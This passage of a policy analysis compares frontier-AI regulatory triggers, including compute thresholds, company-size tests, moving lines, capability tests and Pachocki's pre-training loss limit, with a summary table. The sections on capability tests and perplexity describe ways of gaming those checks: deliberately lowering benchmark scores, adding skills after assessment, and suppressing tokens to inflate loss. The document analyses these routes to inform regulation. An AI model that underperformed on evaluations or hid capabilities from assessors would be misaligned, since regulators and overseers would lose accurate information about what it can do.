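Developers above the line would face larger penalties than under the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for the whole violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that had never trained a model above 10^26 would therefore have more reason to stay below that line. The bill does not address distilled student models or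 compute used to run a model.

*The Great American AI Act*, a draft that circulated in June 2026, also combines a compute line with a revenue test. It would cover roughly the companies that train models above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this draft, unlike the state laws, includes the revenue test in its definition of "frontier developer". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go much further. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require every developer above a compute line to submit its models to the government for testing before selling them. Because this testing can delay a release, the bill is close to the strict law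 in the notch example, under which some developers would halve their compute.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to use less compute to avoid scrutiny. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), in which the law would cover the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, whatever the size of any particular model. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change quickly.

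They object to covering models mainly because companies now combine several models with other software, and the capabilities and risks of the result increasingly depend on that software and on the compute used to run it. A rule tied to a model's characteristics can also go out of date quickly, and they expect that giving an agency the power to update it would be difficult in practice. They don't propose this as the only form of AI regulation, and they leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

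A company already covered would gain nothing from nearly all the routes in the earlier sections, such as selling a distilled student instead of the teacher, restarting the count with a new model, or holding a run at 9 × 10^25 operations. Its duties would also cover heavier reasoning at the time of use, provided the law applied to what the company offers customers as well as what it trains.

The law would still need a rule for deciding which companies are large, and that rule would create its own notch. Suppose the line were $1 billion a year in AI research spending and the duties cost $20 million a year. If a company's revenue rises with the logarithm of its research spending, as it did with compute in the earlier example, a company that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.21 billion would make more profit by stopping at $1 billion. If the duties cost $2 million, the upper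 end of that range would fall to about $1.06 billion.

A revenue threshold is harder to avoid by actually staying small. If a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, turning away $10 million of business would cost it $2 million. Duties costing $2 million would therefore make it worthwhile to stop at $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise have been below $510 million. A company growing 50% a year goes from $500 million to $510 million in under three weeks. Moving the date of a contract or reclassifying some income would cost much less than losing customers, and would resemble the French firms' under-reporting of their headcounts. But auditors check the revenue of large companies, whereas no inspector relied on those headcounts.

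The bigger weakness of covering only large developers is that a small company can have a powerful model. Distillation is cheap, and an open model lets a company start from training that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. The approach depends on the most dangerous systems coming from large developers. That has mostly been true, but it becomes less safe to assume as the cost of catching up falls. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the design choices that California still has to make.

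### Lines that move

A legislature can also keep training compute as the measure and let the threshold change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the figure and add benchmarks as further criteria. It would do so by a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission does not seem to have used this power, and the threshold remains at 10^25.

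The Act's compute threshold legally creates only a presumption, but Caputo expects it to work as a cutoff in practice, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs some way to decide which models to examine. The Act's other ways of designating a model work well while there are only a few well-known companies to watch, but less well as more companies reach the frontier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the compute line at least every two years. The under secretary could raise the line if that would better separate dangerous models from the rest, but could not lower it. The bill also tells the under secretary to take better algorithms into account, even though those are a reason to lower the line.

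A regulator could need to lower or raise the line, depending on whether it wants to keep covering the same capability or the same number of models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a line set at 10^26 operations today would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two to cover the same capability, and it would then cover far more models. To keep the number of covered models steady, the regulator would have to raise the line as training budgets grew.

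One proposal is to set the line at a fraction of the compute used to train the largest model. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a line at a tenth of that compute covered a nearly constant number of new models each year. But the line rises with the largest model, so models as capable as those covered today could later fall below it. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, matching a model exactly at today's line would take only a twelfth of the compute needed to reach the new one.

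A line set at one-tenth of the largest training run also depends on a compute total that the leading company keeps private. Outside guesses for Claude Mythos Preview would put the line between 6 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 series falls between the two. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce the line once a year, but developers planning runs would still have to guess how large their competitors' runs would be.

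A company could also raise a relative line by training a very large model. If Anthropic's delayed pre-training run is as large as Nesov expects, it would raise the line to 1.5 × 10^26, and smaller models from Anthropic and its competitors would no longer be covered. Companies train models that size for other reasons, so the effect would probably be accidental, but the smaller models would be no safer than before. Using the lower of a fixed line and a relative one would prevent this, but would cover more models every year.

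### Capability tests as the trigger

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", as quoted in Transformer. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold.

A trigger based on tests would close more of the ways around a compute threshold than any other proposal, because it would cover a capable model however its developer built it. Gains from distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient training all show up in a model's test scores. Gains from compute spent when the model is used also show up, as long as testers allow the model enough of it.

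But nobody can run the tests before a model exists, so duties to protect it during training would start late. Testing partly trained versions would help, and developers can forecast some scores from much smaller runs, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Those forecasts are less reliable for skills that appear suddenly, which a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

Developers could also lower a model's score without training it to fail, by leaving a tested skill out of training and adding it after the assessment, or by giving the model poor tools. For example, a law that applied to models scoring 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3 would cover GPT-6 Astra with one of the two harnesses described earlier but not with the other, whatever the reasoning setting.

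A regulator could reduce the cost of repeated testing by using an inexpensive benchmark to decide when to run a thorough assessment, for example each time a company's best score rose by five points. This works only if companies don't deliberately lower their benchmark scores, which is easier to do without leaving evidence than hiding a training run from hundreds of staff. Outside evaluators with access to the training data and unfinished versions of the model could look for deliberate underperformance, but the regulator would need these evaluators before it could decide which companies to inspect.

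Anthropic favors capability tests in principle, but Mowshowitz complained on November 30 that the company had not named a concrete measure. In a post four days later, Kaplan named one, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A law using the index would have to specify the internal or the public version, because their scores for o3 differ by about two points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

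A law could also keep the compute line as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggested, and require testing only for models above it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill works roughly this way. Models below the line would go untested, so developers would still have an incentive to stay below it.

### A limit on pre-training loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, which expresses a model's loss as a number of equally likely next tokens (about 2.5 for GPT-4o). Companies would agree to stop at a certain point until they understood their models better, whereas the laws allow a developer to cross their thresholds if it accepts the resulting duties.

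A large advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm or better data, even if the number of operations stays the same. A developer therefore couldn't avoid a perplexity threshold by training more efficiently or by moving work into synthetic data. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

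*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, a given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure misses progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same text, but they worry more about three other problems.

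One problem with using perplexity as the measure is that a developer could make a capable model look worse than it is. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing one. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity on text containing a Z would be infinite too, although it might be excellent at everything else. A subtler version could be hard to spot. If a company suppressed a token that makes up one in every 1,000 in the test text, raising the model's loss on that token from 1 to 40, the average loss would rise by 0.039, more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Auditors could look for such tricks and try to train them away, but some cases would be unclear, such as a company that changes how it splits text into tokens or stops training its models to predict the next token.

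Larsen and colleagues also expect that companies under a limit would keep improving their algorithms without applying them to larger models, so a company that broke the agreement, or stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They would add a limit on research into pre-training algorithms. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI development has this problem, and that a delay can still be worth having if the extra time is useful.

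The last concern is post-training, which is also central to Kaplan's objection that a limit would push developers towards heavy reinforcement learning. The pressure would be stronger than under a transparency law such as SB 53, which lets a developer act on a good idea for a larger model if it pays a few million dollars. A limit would stop the developer from using the idea at all, so its researchers would work on whatever the limit didn't cover. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

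They still conclude that the proposal would help as a first standard, which companies could later extend to post-training, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki's post doesn't name that third party. A limit that leaves post-training open can still slow one source of progress, so Kaplan's objection doesn't defeat this argument. The objection does mean loss alone would be a poor trigger for legal duties, because a law based only on loss would have treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet identically.

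### How each proposal handles the routes

The table shows each proposal on its own, with only the counting rules, if any, in its published text. The wider counting rules discussed earlier, such as adding the teacher model's compute to the student's, could be combined with any proposal that keeps a compute threshold.

| Proposal | Distillation | Post-training | Compute spent in use | Training just below the line | New way round |
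|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 with a size test (Anthropic) | Large companies must assess their students; small companies' students escape | Framework does not specify which stages count | Risk reports would cover what deployed models can do | Little gain for a large company | Reclassify revenue, or divide spending between affiliates |
| 10^26 with tiers (FRONTIER Act) | Student below the line escapes | Counted | Not counted | Pays most for a company's first large model | Keep revenue under $50 million to avoid the upper tiers |
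| Covering large developers (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Large companies' students covered; small distillers escape | Covered | Covered if duties extend to products | No compute line to stay below | Hold spending or revenue down, or build on others' models as a small company |
| Line at a tenth of the largest model | Student below the line escapes | Depends on the counting rule | Not counted | Harder to plan, because the line moves | A single very large run raises the line for everyone |
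| Line that officials can lower (AI Act) | Data generation counts, but the teacher's training probably does not | Counted | Not counted, though a lower line could allow for it | Each change resets the target | Release efficient models before the next change |
| Capability tests | Covers any capable student | Covered | Covered up to the testers' budget | Replaced by scoring just below the trigger | Underperform on the tests, or add skills afterwards |
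| Limit on pre-training loss (Pachocki) | Escapes if it happens after pre-training | Escapes | Escapes | Developers would stop at the limit by design | Heavy reinforcement learning, or inflated loss |
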